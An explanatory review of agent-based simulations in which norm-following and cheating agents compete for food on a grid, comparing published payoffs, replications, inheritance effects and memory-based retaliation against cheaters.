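# Norm followers and cheaters in agent-based simulations: payoffs, reputation and punishment

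## The simulated world: a food-gathering grid with a rule against theft

An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which many separate decision-makers, called agents, act by stated rules while the program records what happens to the group. Social scientists and computer scientists have used such models since the 1980s to study norms, which are rules of conduct that agents ought to follow even when breaking them would benefit the agents. Agents that obey a norm are norm followers, and agents that ignore it when it suits them are cheaters. A norm can make a whole population better off when everyone follows it but leave followers worse off than cheaters when only some do. Much of the research looks for ways to solve this problem.

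Scholars disagree on what a norm is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* distinguishes authors who equate norms with recurring patterns of behaviour from those who look only at beliefs and expectations. Andrighetto, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation*, describe norms as prescriptions that spread through a population without the backing of a law or an authority, and that members maintain by sanctioning one another. Some norms require no sacrifice. Saam and Harrer (1999), in *Simulating Norms, Social Inequality, and Functional Change in Artificial Societies*, borrow an example from the philosopher David Lewis in which two speakers whose telephone call drops need a convention about who rings back, and neither gains by breaking it. A rule against theft does require a sacrifice, because a thief gains by breaking it.

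Simulation suits this kind of problem because a researcher can give the agents one new ability at a time, such as a memory or a way of talking to neighbours, and watch what changes. The researcher is also very free to choose the rules, and Andrighetto and colleagues complain that the field has produced a mass of almost entirely ad hoc models. Hales, who reprogrammed the grid model described below for *Group Reputation Supports Beneficent Norms* (2002), did not try to check its assumptions against any real society and cautioned readers about applying the results to people.

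### The social dilemma

Suppose two agents each have some food, and each can either leave the other's food alone or rob it. The points might run as follows:

- If the other agent leaves your food alone, you get 3 by doing the same and 5 by robbing.
- If the other agent robs you, you get 0 by leaving its food alone and 1 by robbing it back.

Robbing earns more points on both lines. Two self-interested agents will therefore both rob and end up with 1 point each, when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. The wider term "social dilemma" covers any situation in which each individual gains by cheating but everyone loses if everyone cheats.

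With more than two players, the usual version is the public goods game. Each of n players starts with a sum e and puts some part of it, c, into a shared pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor r, where 1 < r < n, and divides the result equally. A player ends with e − c + r × (sum of all contributions) / n. Each coin contributed returns only r/n of a coin to its giver, which is less than one, so a player always ends with more by keeping the money. For example, if four players have 10 coins each and the pool doubles, each ends with 20 when all four give everything. If one player gives nothing and the others give everything, that player ends with 25 and the other three with 15. If nobody gives, everyone stays at 10. Giardini, Conte and Paolucci (2017), in *Reputation for Complex Societies*, add that large groups make the problem worse, because people in them mostly deal with strangers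 who will have little chance to return a favour.

The dilemma in the grid model comes from crowding rather than from a payoff table. Hales points out that tightly packed agents can keep snatching the same food from one another without anyone eating it, when all of them would be better off sharing.

### Scoring less and dying out

In a simulation, "doing worse" can mean earning a lower payoff or becoming less common. In the grid model it means earning a lower payoff, because each agent keeps the same strategy for the whole run, has no offspring and copies nobody. The payoff is the agent's stock of energy, which the literature calls strength. Norm followers that do worse than cheaters end the run with less strength, but they remain in the population. An agent whose strength reaches zero dies and is not replaced, but Hales reports that this happened to one or two agents at most, in a small share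 of the runs.

Other models add selection, so that high-scoring strategies spread and low-scoring ones become rarer. Robert Axelrod's norms game of 1986 does this, as does the model in *Modelling the Emergence of Possession Norms using Memes* (Flentge, Polani and Uthmann, 2001). The 2001 model extends Sugarscape, an artificial world where agents gather sugar on a 50 by 50 grid, have children and die. Some agents had a trait that made them mark cells as their own and leave other agents' marked cells alone. Parents passed the trait on to their children, and neighbours could also pick it up or lose it through contact. When half of the 400 starting agents carried the trait and nobody punished theft, agents without it had more children, and the trait vanished in all but two runs. Where agents needed more than the minimum of sugar to live, the population then usually died out too, because without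 respect for marked cells the sugar had no time to grow back and the agents became too poor to reproduce.

Saam and Harrer let agents on the food grid learn their conduct from the agents they met. One of the two groups almost always disappeared. Saam and Harrer attribute this to the random scattering of food, which keeps a minority from clustering together for protection. A gap in strength between the groups therefore suggests which one selection might favor if the model included selection, but not how fast the other would decline or whether some of it would survive in part of the grid.

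### The grid and its rules

Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi introduced the grid model in their 1995 chapter *Understanding the Functions of Norms in Social Groups through Simulation*. Earlier work in artificial intelligence had treated norms mainly as conventions that help agents coordinate, but Conte and Castelfranchi wanted to see whether a norm could limit aggression. Castelfranchi, Conte and Mario Paolucci reran and extended the model in *Normative Reputation and the Costs of Compliance* (1998). Staller and Petta give the fullest account of the original rules in *Introducing Emotions into the Computational Study of Social Norms* (2001), for which they rebuilt the model to test agents with simple emotions.

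The world is a grid of 10 by 10 cells whose edges wrap round, so an agent walking off the right side comes back on the left. Each cell can hold one agent and one food item. Fifty agents, each with a strength of 40, and 25 food items, each worth 20, start in random cells. The grid is crowded, with agents in half the cells and one food item for every two agents.

An agent can "see" food and other agents in the four cells directly above, below, left and right of its own. It can also "smell" food, though not agents, in the eight cells it could reach in two steps. It cannot move diagonally. In each round, an agent that is not already eating takes the first available action on a fixed list.

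| Order | Action | Condition | Cost in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eat | Food in the agent's own cell | 0 |
| 2 | Move to food it sees | Free food in a neighbouring cell | 1 |
| 3 | Move towards food it smells | Food two steps away | 1 |
| 4 | Attack | An eater in a neighbouring cell, and an attack rule that permits it | 4, plus 4 for the victim |
| 5 | Move at random | A free neighbouring cell | 1 |
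| 6 | Stay put | Nothing else possible | 0 |

Eating takes two rounds. If nobody interrupts, the eater then gains the full 20 points, the item disappears, and a new one appears in a random cell, which keeps the number of items at 25. Agents can attack another agent only while it is eating.

In a fight, the stronger agent gets the food, and the eater keeps it if the two are equally strong. Both agents lose 4 points whatever the outcome, and a thief has to start the two-round meal from the beginning. In the original version, all agents act at the same time. When several head for the same cell, the program picks one at random to move there and the rest stay where they are. When several attack the same eater, the strongest attacker takes the food, but only if it is stronger than the eater. The eater loses 4 points for each attacker, so it can lose 16 points in a single round if it has neighbours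 on all four sides.

With these values, theft makes the group poorer. A thief that finishes its stolen meal gains 16 points net, while the victim loses 4 points and the meal, which was worth 20. Without the attack, the victim would have gained 20, so the pair together is 8 points worse off. Theft also delays new food for everyone, which may matter more than the 8 points, because a fresh item appears only when someone finishes an old one.

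### Three rules for attacking

The agents differ only in what they do at the fourth item on the list, when they have found no free food and a neighbour is eating.

- A blind agent attacks any eater within reach, without regard to its own strength or the eater's.
- A strategic agent attacks an eater only if that eater is no stronger than itself.
- A normative agent, the norm follower of this model, does not attack an eater that owns the food it is eating.

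The norm is called finder-keeper. An agent owns food that appears near it, and a flag on each item shows every agent who owns it. Nothing in the published rules stops an agent, norm follower or not, from eating unattended food that belongs to another agent. But norm followers may attack an agent that does this, because it isn't the owner. They may also attack a thief that is eating stolen food.

The strategic rule allows agents to attack equals, but these attacks always fail because a tie leaves the food with the eater, and the attacker loses 4 points. Ties should be most common in the opening rounds, when all agents are still close to their starting 40 points. In the later description by Giardini and colleagues, two of whom worked on the 1998 version, strategic agents attack only weaker eaters, which would avoid this loss.

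Saam and Harrer object to the way the model divides agents into followers and cheaters. They argue that the strategic agents cannot, strictly speaking, violate the norm because they were never subject to it. The norm is a fixed line in the followers' program and is missing from the strategic agents' program. This is a fair objection to the word "cheater", but it doesn't affect how much food each group ends up with.

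Staller and Petta object instead that people obey a norm on some occasions and break it on others, while an agent on the grid does one or the other for the whole run. They built agents that weigh hunger, defined as 8,000 minus current strength, against a set value for concern with the norm. An agent attacked a rightful owner only while its hunger was at least as great as that value. Agents thus began as thieves and became law-abiding as they grew stronger, and a higher value made this happen sooner. Across populations with different values, average strength rose almost steadily with concern for the norm. The norm therefore seems to benefit a uniform population even when its agents obey it only some of the time.

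### Matches and measures

A match lasts 2,000 rounds, and an experiment consists of 100 matches that differ only in their random starting positions and random choices. In some experiments, all 50 agents follow the same attack rule. In others, 25 agents follow one rule and 25 another, and the researchers report each group's results separately.

The experiments record three measures. Strength is the average energy per agent at the end of the match. The spread of strength is the standard deviation across agents at that point, and it measures inequality. (Hales labels this column "Var" but explains in a note that it holds standard deviations.) The number of attacks is counted over the whole match. Each published figure is the mean over 100 matches. The standard deviation next to it is usually small and shows how much the matches differed from one another, not how unequal the agents were.

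The strength figure must be the average energy per agent, as Saam and Harrer, Staller and Petta, and Giardini and colleagues describe it, although Hales describes it as the total for all agents. For a population of blind agents, Castelfranchi and colleagues report a strength of 4,287 and a spread of 1,443. If 4,287 were the total for 50 agents, the average would be about 86. Even if one agent held all the energy, the most unequal division possible, the standard deviation would be 4,287 × √49 / 50, or about 600, well below the reported 1,443. Hales's own figures are also too widely spread for strength to be a total.

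The figure is also plausible as an average. With 25 food items and two rounds to a meal, the agents can finish at most 12.5 meals per round, worth 250 points, or 5 points per agent. Over 2,000 rounds, the maximum is 10,000 points per agent, before subtracting points for walking and fighting. The blind population averages a little over two-fifths of that.

Later papers often credit numbers such as 4,287 to the 1995 chapter, but they come from the 1998 rerun. Staller and Petta found that the absolute figures in the original chapter were much lower than their own, while the rerun's figures were close to theirs. Neither they nor Castelfranchi and colleagues explain the difference.

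### Where the published versions differ

Published descriptions of the model differ on when each agent acts, who owns food, and what a norm follower does when the eater is stronger, so anyone who programs the model from them has to choose which to follow.

| Description | Timing of actions | Owner of a food item | Norm follower also avoids stronger eaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saam and Harrer | One agent after another | Agents next to it | No |
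| Staller and Petta | All at once | Agents next to it | No |
| Hales | Agents drawn at random, one at a time | The nearest agent | Yes |
| Giardini and colleagues, on the original | All at once | Up to five nearby agents | Not mentioned |

When agents act one after another rather than simultaneously, several neighbours can no longer rob the same eater at once, because the victim has no food left after the first successful theft. But the same item can now be stolen several times within a round, which is probably why the sequential versions produce more attacks. For an all-blind population, the two simultaneous versions give 9,235 attacks per match (Castelfranchi and colleagues) and 9,245 (Staller and Petta), while the two sequential versions give 14,134 (Saam and Harrer) and 15,943 (Hales).

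Hales's version schedules turns the most loosely. The program draws one agent at random, lets it act, and puts it back before the next draw, with 50 draws to a round. On average, about 36% of the agents get no turn in a given round while others get two or three, so an eater may stay exposed to theft for quite a while. Hales writes that a meal takes two turns, but the pseudo-code lists three steps: picking up the food, preparing it and eating it.

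Saam and Harrer, and Staller and Petta, write that agents receive ownership of the food in their neighbourhood at the beginning of a match. Taken literally, this would leave all later food without an owner, and the norm would lapse once the agents had eaten the first 25 items. Hales and Giardini and colleagues both have the program assign owners whenever a new item appears, which is surely the workable reading. The number of owners per item still differs. An owner might stand on the item's own cell or any of the four neighbouring cells, so with half of all cells occupied, a new item would have about two and a half owners on average, compared with one under Hales's rule. When items have fewer owners, fewer meals are protected and a norm follower has less to give up.

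The treatment of stronger eaters matters most for comparing norm followers with cheaters. Under the rules given by Saam and Harrer and by Staller and Petta, a norm follower is a blind agent with a norm added. It spares owners but attacks any other eater, however strong, and loses 4 points each time it attacks one it can't beat. A strategic agent never attacks a stronger eater, so if strategic agents do better, some of their lead may come from choosing fights more carefully. Hales's norm follower is a strategic agent with a norm added, so when it does worse than the strategic agents, only its respect for owners can explain the difference.

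## Why norm followers end up poorer than cheaters in mixed populations

Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci (1998) simulated a separate population for each of the three attack rules. The population in which every agent followed the finder-keeper norm ended up richest and most equal, with the fewest attacks.

| All 50 agents are | Average strength | Spread of strength | Attacks per match |
|---|---|---|---|
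| Norm followers | 5,585 | 604 | 3,018 |
| Strategic | 4,727 | 1,775 | 4,634 |
| Blind | 4,287 | 1,443 | 9,235 |

When 25 followers shared the grid with 25 strategic agents, their ranking reversed. The strategic agents averaged 5,897 points and the followers 2,634, less than half of what followers had earned when all the agents were followers.

### What a uniform population gains

Part of the followers' advantage comes from losing less energy in fights. In every attack, the two fighters lose 8 points between them. Over a match, each agent loses about 480 points this way in the all-follower population, 740 in the all-strategic one and 1,480 in the all-blind one. This difference accounts for about three quarters of the followers' lead over blind agents, but less than a third of their lead over strategic agents. The rest of the lead over strategic agents probably comes from uninterrupted meals,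 which bring new food onto the grid sooner.

The followers still attacked one another 3,018 times, because the norm protects only agents that are eating their own food.

Who gets attacked also explains the differences in spread. In an all-strategic population, hardly anyone attacks the strongest agents, while nearly everyone can attack the weakest. As Hales points out, the strong get stronger and the weak get weaker. Blind agents attack strong and weak alike, which leaves them somewhat more equal and much poorer. Among followers, protection depends on who owned the food first, which is largely luck, and that luck tends to even out over 2,000 rounds.

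### What happens when only half obey

Castelfranchi and colleagues tried all three pairings of the attack rules, and Hales reprints their results. The last column shows the attacks that the group itself made.

| Population | Group | Average strength | Spread within the group | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic agents and followers | Strategic | 5,897 | 1,219 | 3,168 |
| | Followers | 2,634 | 651 | 2,034 |
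| Blind agents and followers | Blind | 5,221 | 1,393 | 4,911 |
| | Followers | 4,124 | 590 | 1,856 |
| Strategic and blind agents | Strategic | 4,890 | 1,287 | 2,437 |
| | Blind | 4,142 | 1,855 | 4,686 |

Followers ended up poorer than both kinds of cheater. Even when mixed with blind agents, they ended slightly poorer than agents in an all-blind population, where nobody respects property. Strategic agents mixed with followers ended richer than followers in an all-follower population. Castelfranchi and colleagues conclude that only the followers lose out from the norm, while the other agents benefit from their presence.

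The mixed population as a whole also did badly, averaging 4,266 points per agent across its strategic and follower halves. This was well below the all-strategic population's 4,727 and about level with the all-blind population, so a norm that only half the agents followed was worse for this population than no norm. Each follower had 2,951 points fewer than in an all-follower population, while each strategic agent had only 1,170 more than in an all-strategic one, so the strategic agents gained less than half of what the followers lost.

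The followers' own attacks are a likely cause. The mixed population fought 5,202 times per match, more often than the all-strategic one. Under the original rules, a follower that has just lost its meal can attack the thief even if it has no chance of winning, and both then lose 4 points. Hales's followers leave stronger eaters alone, and they made only 320 attacks per match when mixed with strategic agents. With half its agents following the norm, that mixed population averaged 4,092 points, slightly less than the 4,134 of Hales's all-strategic population.

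The mixed population of norm followers and blind agents averaged 4,673 points, about 390 more than the all-blind population, but the followers scored over a thousand points less than the blind agents.

The followers had a low spread of 651 because they were all similarly poor. When strategic agents and followers are counted together, the spread is about 1,900, wider than in any of the uniform populations. Roughly three quarters of the variance comes from the gap between the two halves.

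### The encounter in energy units

Suppose two neighbours each find one meal of their own. While the first eats, the second stands next to it, hungry and slightly stronger. By the time the second finds food, the first has become the stronger. This can easily happen early in a match, when everyone has close to 40 points.

A successful theft brings the thief 16 points (20 for the meal minus 4 for the fight) and costs the victim 24 (the lost meal plus 4). Leaving out the cost of walking, and assuming that thieves finish what they steal, the two meals turn out as follows:

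- If both agents are followers, each eats its own meal and gains 20.
- If both are strategic, each loses its own meal and steals the other's. Each gains 16 and loses 4, which leaves 12.
- If one is strategic and the other a follower, the strategic agent eats its own meal in peace and steals the other one, for a total of 36. The follower loses 4.

The choice between stealing and obeying is a prisoner's dilemma. Against a follower, an agent gets 36 points by stealing and 20 by obeying. Against a strategic agent, it gets 12 by stealing and loses 4 by obeying. In both cases, obeying lowers its own score by 16 points and raises its neighbour's by 24, so the pair gains 8 points but the agent that obeys is worse off. Followers gain overall only if their neighbours obey too. A cheater benefits because followers leave its food alone, and it gives up no points in return.

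The simulated averages fall in the same order as the four outcomes of the encounter, from best to worst: 5,897 points for a strategic agent among followers, 5,585 for a follower among followers, 4,727 for a strategic agent among its own kind, and 2,634 for a follower among strategic agents. The comparison is loose, because every agent in the mixed population also has neighbours of its own kind. Blind agents don't quite fit the pattern. Mixed with followers, they earned 5,221 points, more than they earned by themselves but less than followers earn among followers.

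One theft also makes the next one easier, an effect that doesn't show up in a single encounter. If nobody interferes with a meal, the eater gains 20 points on its neighbour. If the neighbour steals it, the neighbour gains 16 points and the eater loses 4, so the neighbour gains 20 points on the eater. The theft therefore shifts the gap between them by 40 points, which is as much as an agent's starting strength. Since the stronger agent always wins, a follower that loses a few early meals soon has neighbours it can no longer beat, and its right to attack thieves is then of very little use.

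### Why strategic agents take more than blind ones

Followers lost far more to strategic agents than to blind ones, although strategic agents attacked less often. A rough measure of the damage per attack is how much poorer followers were than in a population made up only of followers, divided by the number of attacks the other half of the population made. This comes to about 23 points per strategic attack and 7 per blind attack.

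The victim of a theft loses 24 points, so if thefts caused all the followers' losses, nearly every strategic attack took a meal from a follower. The true share must be lower, because some of the losses came from the followers' own failed attacks. The same calculation on Hales's figures gives 11 points for strategic attacks and 5 for the others, so strategic attacks still did more than twice the damage. Both numbers are smaller, perhaps because several agents can steal the same item in quick succession in that version.

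A blind agent gets no food when it attacks a stronger eater, and when it robs another blind agent, the group as a whole gains none. A strategic agent attacks only eaters it can beat. As the followers grow weaker, they make up more of these targets, while the richer strategic agents are protected by their strength. Attacking selectively helps even where there is no norm to exploit. When strategic and blind agents shared a grid, the strategic agents outscored the blind ones by 748 points.

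### How well the results replicate

Three other teams have rebuilt the model. Staller and Petta repeated the experiments with uniform populations, as did Saam and Harrer. Hales repeated the experiments with both uniform and mixed populations.

| Average strength | Castelfranchi and colleagues | Staller and Petta | Saam and Harrer | Hales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All followers | 5,585 | 5,958 | 7,405 | 4,451 |
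| All strategic | 4,727 | 4,656 | 5,962 | 4,134 |
| All blind | 4,287 | 4,027 | 4,848 | 3,863 |
| Strategic, mixed with followers | 5,897 | – | – | 5,384 |
| Followers, mixed with strategic | 2,634 | – | – | 2,800 |
| Blind, mixed with followers | 5,221 | – | – | 5,051 |
| Followers, mixed with blind | 4,124 | – | – | 3,037 |

The ranking is the same every time, but the size of the norm's benefit varies. In uniform populations, followers ended 28% richer than strategic agents in Staller and Petta's program but only 8% richer in Hales's.

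Saam and Harrer's agents are the richest, at least partly because they act one after another, so eaters don't face simultaneous attacks and agents don't waste moves by heading for the same cell. Hales's agents also act one at a time, yet they are the poorest. Hales attributes the differences between versions to the order in which agents act, but the three-step meal in the published pseudo-code may matter more. If the program followed that pseudo-code, the most an agent could earn on average would fall from 10,000 points to about 6,700.

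The number of attacks among followers varies even more, from 940 per match in Hales's version to 1,809 in Saam and Harrer's and 3,018 in the original. Staller and Petta counted 1,474 although they kept the original timing, so timing can't explain all of the variation. Differences in how the programs assign owners to new food might explain some of it. Staller and Petta's low count confirms that new food gets an owner, because followers would otherwise have fought about as often as blind agents for most of the match.

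There is less evidence for the mixed populations. Saam and Harrer ran them only with sanctions and transfer payments added, so just two programs tested them without these additions. Hales thanks Conte and Paolucci for answering questions about the original program, so the two are not fully independent.

Strategic agents choose their fights more carefully than the original followers, but respecting ownership also lowers followers' scores in both programs. The original followers don't check an eater's strength, so they are best compared with blind agents, which they trail by 1,097 points. Hales's followers do check, so they are best compared with strategic agents, which they trail by 2,584 points.

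Castelfranchi and colleagues report that norm followers did better on a densely populated grid than on a sparse one, but did not catch up with cheaters at any density unless agents exchanged information. Hales did not vary the density.

### Inheritance and unequal food

The norm made uniform populations richer and more equal, but Saam and Harrer suspected that it increased equality only when everyone had the same opportunities. Citing Marx, they argued that a rule protecting possessions would increase inequality in a society that was already unequal, and they tested this on uniform populations.

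In the first experiment, agents had a chance to reproduce every 100 rounds. An agent and a neighbour pooled their strength, divided it between two children and died. The children then took their places. In one version, each child inherited half of the strength. In another, one child inherited 90% and the other 10%.

In the second experiment, stronger agents got more valuable food. An item that appeared on an agent's cell was worth 20 + β × (strength − 40) points, with a minimum of 20, so a larger β gave stronger agents a larger advantage. Agents ate large items in portions of 20 points, each taking two rounds. In a final version, Saam and Harrer let agents eat an item of any size in one meal.

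The table gives average strength, then the spread, then the spread divided by the average in brackets.

| Condition | Followers | Strategic | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 7,405; 404 (0.05) | 5,962; 1,967 (0.33) | 4,848; 1,690 (0.35) |
| Equal inheritance | 7,387; 77 (0.01) | 5,935; 244 (0.04) | 4,832; 202 (0.04) |
| 90/10 inheritance | 7,404; 11,392 (1.54) | 5,958; 9,304 (1.56) | 4,852; 7,662 (1.58) |
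| Unequal food, β = 0.2 | 8,569; 2,275 (0.27) | 7,755; 6,070 (0.78) | 5,368; 4,832 (0.90) |
| Unequal food, β = 10 | 9,096; 7,879 (0.87) | 8,844; 8,453 (0.96) | 6,655; 7,651 (1.15) |
| Unequal food, β = 0.0375, no limit | 842,996; 331,122 (0.39) | 280,354; 224,561 (0.80) | 246,394; 192,707 (0.78) |

Followers had the highest average strength in every condition. Under 90/10 inheritance, their strength also varied the most, while that of blind agents varied the least. The same happened with unequal food once Saam and Harrer removed the eating limit, though they advise caution about that result because the numbers became so large. They conclude that the norm reduces inequality in equal societies and increases it in most unequal ones.

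That conclusion depends on measuring inequality by the standard deviation, which would double if every agent became twice as rich, even though nobody's share had changed. Dividing the standard deviation by average wealth removes this effect. By that measure, followers were the most equal population in all six conditions, though only barely under 90/10 inheritance. The experiments show that the norm can't undo an unequal inheritance, but not that it makes shares more unequal.

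### If agents copied the richer strategy

Half the agents on the grid remain followers however poor they become. The simulation therefore does not account for people who may start to cheat when they see their neighbours prosper by cheating.

The encounter above suggests that followers would gradually disappear if agents copied whoever was richer. If p is the share of followers among the agents one meets, a strategic agent earns an average of 12 + 24p points over the two meals, and a follower earns 24p − 4. More followers make everyone richer, but the strategic agent is always 16 points ahead. By the original figures, a population that began with nearly all followers would fall from about 5,585 points per agent to 4,727, a loss of 15%, even though each agent that switched was copying someone richer. This is only an extrapolation, because the published runs cover just the half-and-half case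 and the real lead may vary with p.

In Flentge and colleagues' sugar-gathering model, respect for other agents' marked cells nearly always died out. At first, neighbours copied one another's traits regardless of wealth. Respect disappeared faster when the researchers made the poorer agent always copy the richer one, and also when they turned copying off so that only parents passed on the trait. Copying regardless of wealth had slowed the decline because it sometimes spread respect, the less profitable behaviour.

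In one run, the share of agents with the norm-following trait stayed near half for the first 100 steps, while the population was shrinking. As the population recovered to a peak of about 600 agents, the share fell to between 10% and 20%. The trait vanished in the next decline, and the whole population later died out. Cheating therefore spread fastest while the population was growing, well before the damage to the group became visible.

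Respect for property did not always make these populations larger. Where agents needed very little sugar, the landscape could support about 150 more of them without this trait, because owners left some of their sugar uncollected. Paolucci and Conte (1999), in *Reproduction of Normative Agents*, also studied reproduction in a model of aggression control, but their agents knew one another's reputations.

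A quite different model also puts the conscientious side at a disadvantage. In *Social Norms and the Dominance of Low-Doers*, Proietti and Franco (2018) model an organisation whose members repeatedly exchange work of high or low quality. Every member most prefers to deliver low quality and receive high (4 points), and least prefers the reverse (1 point). High-minded members would rather exchange high-quality work (3 points) than low-quality work (2 points), and low-minded members have the opposite preference. Each type follows the norm that suits it. High-minded members deliver high quality until their partner delivers low, while low-minded members deliver low quality from the start.

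When a high-minded member meets a low-minded one, the high-minded member gets 1 point in the first exchange and the low-minded member gets 4. The high-minded member then retaliates with poor work, and from then on gets 2 points per exchange while the low-minded member gets 3. In simulations where everyone could deal with everyone else and richer members stayed longer, the low-minded did much better than the high-minded. The only high-minded members who could withstand them were those who were not selfish, and so preferred an exchange in which both sides did good work even to getting good work in return for poor work.

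Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, which gives the low-minded member more points for an exchange of poor work because it minds poor work less. Unlike the followers on the grid, the high-minded members retaliate against partners who let them down. Retaliation shrinks their disadvantage from 3 points per exchange to 1, but they never catch up.

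## Remembering who cheated and refusing them protection

The followers described so far leave a thief's food alone however often the thief robs them. Castelfranchi, Conte and Paolucci's first remedy was to make each follower remember who robbed it and stop respecting that agent's property. This is conditional compliance, which means obeying the norm only towards agents not known as cheaters.

### What a follower remembers

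In Hales's description of the mechanism, each follower labels every other agent either "respectful" or "cheater", and all agents start out as respectful. A follower changes an agent's label to "cheater" only when that agent attacks the follower while the follower is eating food it owns, whether or not the attacker gets the food. The label doesn't change if the follower sees another agent being robbed or loses food it didn't own.

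Once an agent is marked as a cheater, the follower applies the strategic rule to it. The follower will then attack the cheater even when the cheater is eating its own food, as long as the cheater is no stronger than the follower. The follower still follows the norm towards everyone else.

Followers never remove a mark. This does no harm in this experiment because agents keep the same strategy for life and every mark is correct. A follower attacks a rightful owner only if it has marked that owner as a cheater, so it never gives another follower a reason to mark it.

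Saam and Harrer state the rule slightly differently, writing that followers respect the norm only with agents known to be respectful. Taken literally, this means followers would rob strangers. In Hales's version, followers trust strangers until attacked.

### What the memory was worth

Both teams tested the memory in populations of 25 followers and 25 strategic agents.

| Version | Strength of strategic agents | Strength of followers | Attacks by strategic agents | Attacks by followers |
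|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi and colleagues, no memory | 5,897 | 2,634 | 3,168 | 2,034 |
| Castelfranchi and colleagues, private memory | 5,973 | 3,764 | 3,142 | 1,284 |
| Hales, no memory | 5,384 | 2,800 | 3,800 | 320 |
| Hales, private memory | 5,329 | 2,870 | 3,733 | 379 |

In the original program, followers scored 1,130 points more with memory than without it, which cut their deficit by about a third. They still scored less than agents in populations without the norm, whether all strategic (4,727) or all blind (4,287). But the population as a whole averaged 4,869 points per agent, up from 4,266 without memory and slightly above the all-strategic figure.

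In Hales's program, memory added only 70 points to the followers' average and hardly changed the average for the whole population. Hales suggests that the benefit shrinks when agents act one at a time and in random order. Two other differences between the programs probably also reduced it.

One is that the original followers attack non-owners without checking their strength. When such a follower marks a cheater, it switches to a rule that includes this check, so the memory also makes it more careful. This would explain why the original followers attacked less often once they had a memory, even though they were allowed to attack more targets. Hales's followers were already careful, and they attacked slightly more often. But the extra care can't account for most of the original followers' gain of 1,130 points each. Launching 750 fewer attacks saved them only about 120 points each, and the rest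 must have come mainly from eating more.

Food items also have fewer owners in Hales's version, so agents there eat their own food less often. Fewer robberies lead to a mark, and a marked cheater has less protection to lose.

Giardini and colleagues, the team behind the original model, later wrote that private memory gave norm followers no significant advantage, because each agent still had to gain its knowledge at its own expense. This conclusion fits Hales's numbers better than those from the original model, unless they meant an advantage over the cheaters.

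### The price of 625 lessons

With 25 followers and 25 cheaters, there are 625 follower-cheater pairs. Followers don't share what they know, so each has to learn about each cheater separately. A cheater that has robbed 24 followers still looks respectful to the twenty-fifth.

A follower normally loses 24 points, from a lost meal and a fight, each time it learns that another agent is a cheater. Learning about all 25 cheaters would lose it 600 points, and the whole group would lose 15,000. The loss of 600 points is substantial, but it is only about a quarter of the 2,209 points by which the original followers trailed the cheaters.

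Followers also need time to learn who cheats. Suppose that the cheaters in the original program spread their 3,142 attacks evenly over the match and over the followers, and that every attack hit a follower eating its own food. Each of the 625 pairs of follower and cheater would then have about five such attacks per match, and in half of the pairs the follower would have identified the cheater after roughly 275 rounds. If only half of the attacks were of this kind, it would take about 550 rounds. By then many followers would know whom to rob but be too weak to do it, because each theft widens the gap in strength.

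A marked cheater can also still rob the same follower as often as before. Agents on the grid can't flee, hide food or defend a neighbour, so the memory changes only whom a follower attacks. This contradicts Hales's statement that a follower warned about a cheater need never be cheated by it. In the original program, cheaters attacked almost exactly as often when followers remembered them as when followers remembered nothing.

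### Too weak to retaliate

The payoffs in the two-meal encounter from the previous section depend heavily on strength. When a strategic agent meets a follower, the strategic agent gets 36 points and the follower loses 4.

Now let the follower know that its neighbour is a cheater, and let q be the share of encounters in which it is strong enough to rob the cheater back. A successful robbery brings the follower 16 points and costs the cheater 24, so their average scores become:

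- follower against a known cheater: 16q − 4
- cheater against that follower: 36 − 24q

Followers still get 20 points each when they meet each other, and cheaters get 12. If half of everyone's neighbours are followers and half are cheaters, a follower averages 8 + 8q points per encounter and a cheater 24 − 12q. These are equal at q = 0.8, so followers would need to be strong enough to retaliate in four out of five encounters to match cheaters, even without counting the points they lose while learning who the cheaters are. If they could retaliate in every later encounter, they would still need more than five encounters with each neighbour to make up for the first, in which the cheater robs them without reprisal.

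On the grid they fell far short of this. By the end of a match in the original program, the average cheater had 5,973 points with a spread of 1,314, and the average follower had 3,764 with a spread of 631. If strength followed a bell curve within each group, the follower would be at least as strong as the cheater in only about one random pairing in fifteen. Hales's figures give nearly the same result. The odds were better early in the match, when agents were closer in strength, but followers had few marks to act on then.

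The number of attacks in Hales's program also suggests that followers rarely got to retaliate. Followers with a memory made 59 more attacks per match than those without one, or between two and three extra attacks per follower in 2,000 rounds. If all of these extra attacks had succeeded, each cheater would have lost about 57 points, which is close to the 55 points by which the cheaters' average fell.

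### Whether robbing a cheater is punishment

Castelfranchi and colleagues present retaliation as a way for followers to "impose a price for transgression". After robbing a follower, a cheater can no longer eat its own food safely next to that follower. In their view, this makes aggression less advantageous and restores fairness between the two groups.

Saam and Harrer agree that this looks like a sanction but deny that it is one, because followers cannot sanction agents for violating a norm that never applied to them. In their view, the followers break the norm, because the finder-keeper rule protects any agent eating its own food, including cheaters.

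Whether followers break the norm by retaliating depends on how the norm is worded. A rule against robbing anyone of food they own forbids retaliation, but a rule against robbing anyone who respects other people's food allows it. Some human communities have had rules of the second kind. Bhui, Chudek and Henrich describe one on the Fijian island of Yasawa in *How Exploitation Launched Human Cooperation*. Villagers who repeatedly fail to contribute to communal work lose their good name through gossip, and other people, often those with an old grudge, may then steal their crops. The village would normally investigate such a theft, but it ignores thefts from people with a bad reputation. Medieval Scandinavian law had a harsher version. *Discipline or Punish?* (2020) describes outlawry in Iceland as the loss of the law's protection, which left the outlaw liable to be killed.

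Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, argue that denying rule-breakers the benefits of cooperation and membership can count as law enforcement. They call this "outcasting" and give medieval Iceland and the World Trade Organization as examples. Retaliation on the grid is similar because the follower withdraws a benefit the cheater used to have. But outcasting is non-violent, while the follower attacks. Followers on the grid also don't cast cheaters out as a community, so a marked cheater keeps the protection of every follower it hasn't yet attacked.

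These examples don't refute Saam and Harrer's first point. An Icelandic outlaw had been subject to the law before losing its protection, whereas the strategic agents were never subject to the norm. But they did benefit from it, and a follower can stop giving them that benefit even if they never owed the follower anything. "Price" therefore seems a fair word for what the follower tries to impose, while "sanction" would wrongly imply that the strategic agents were subject to the norm.

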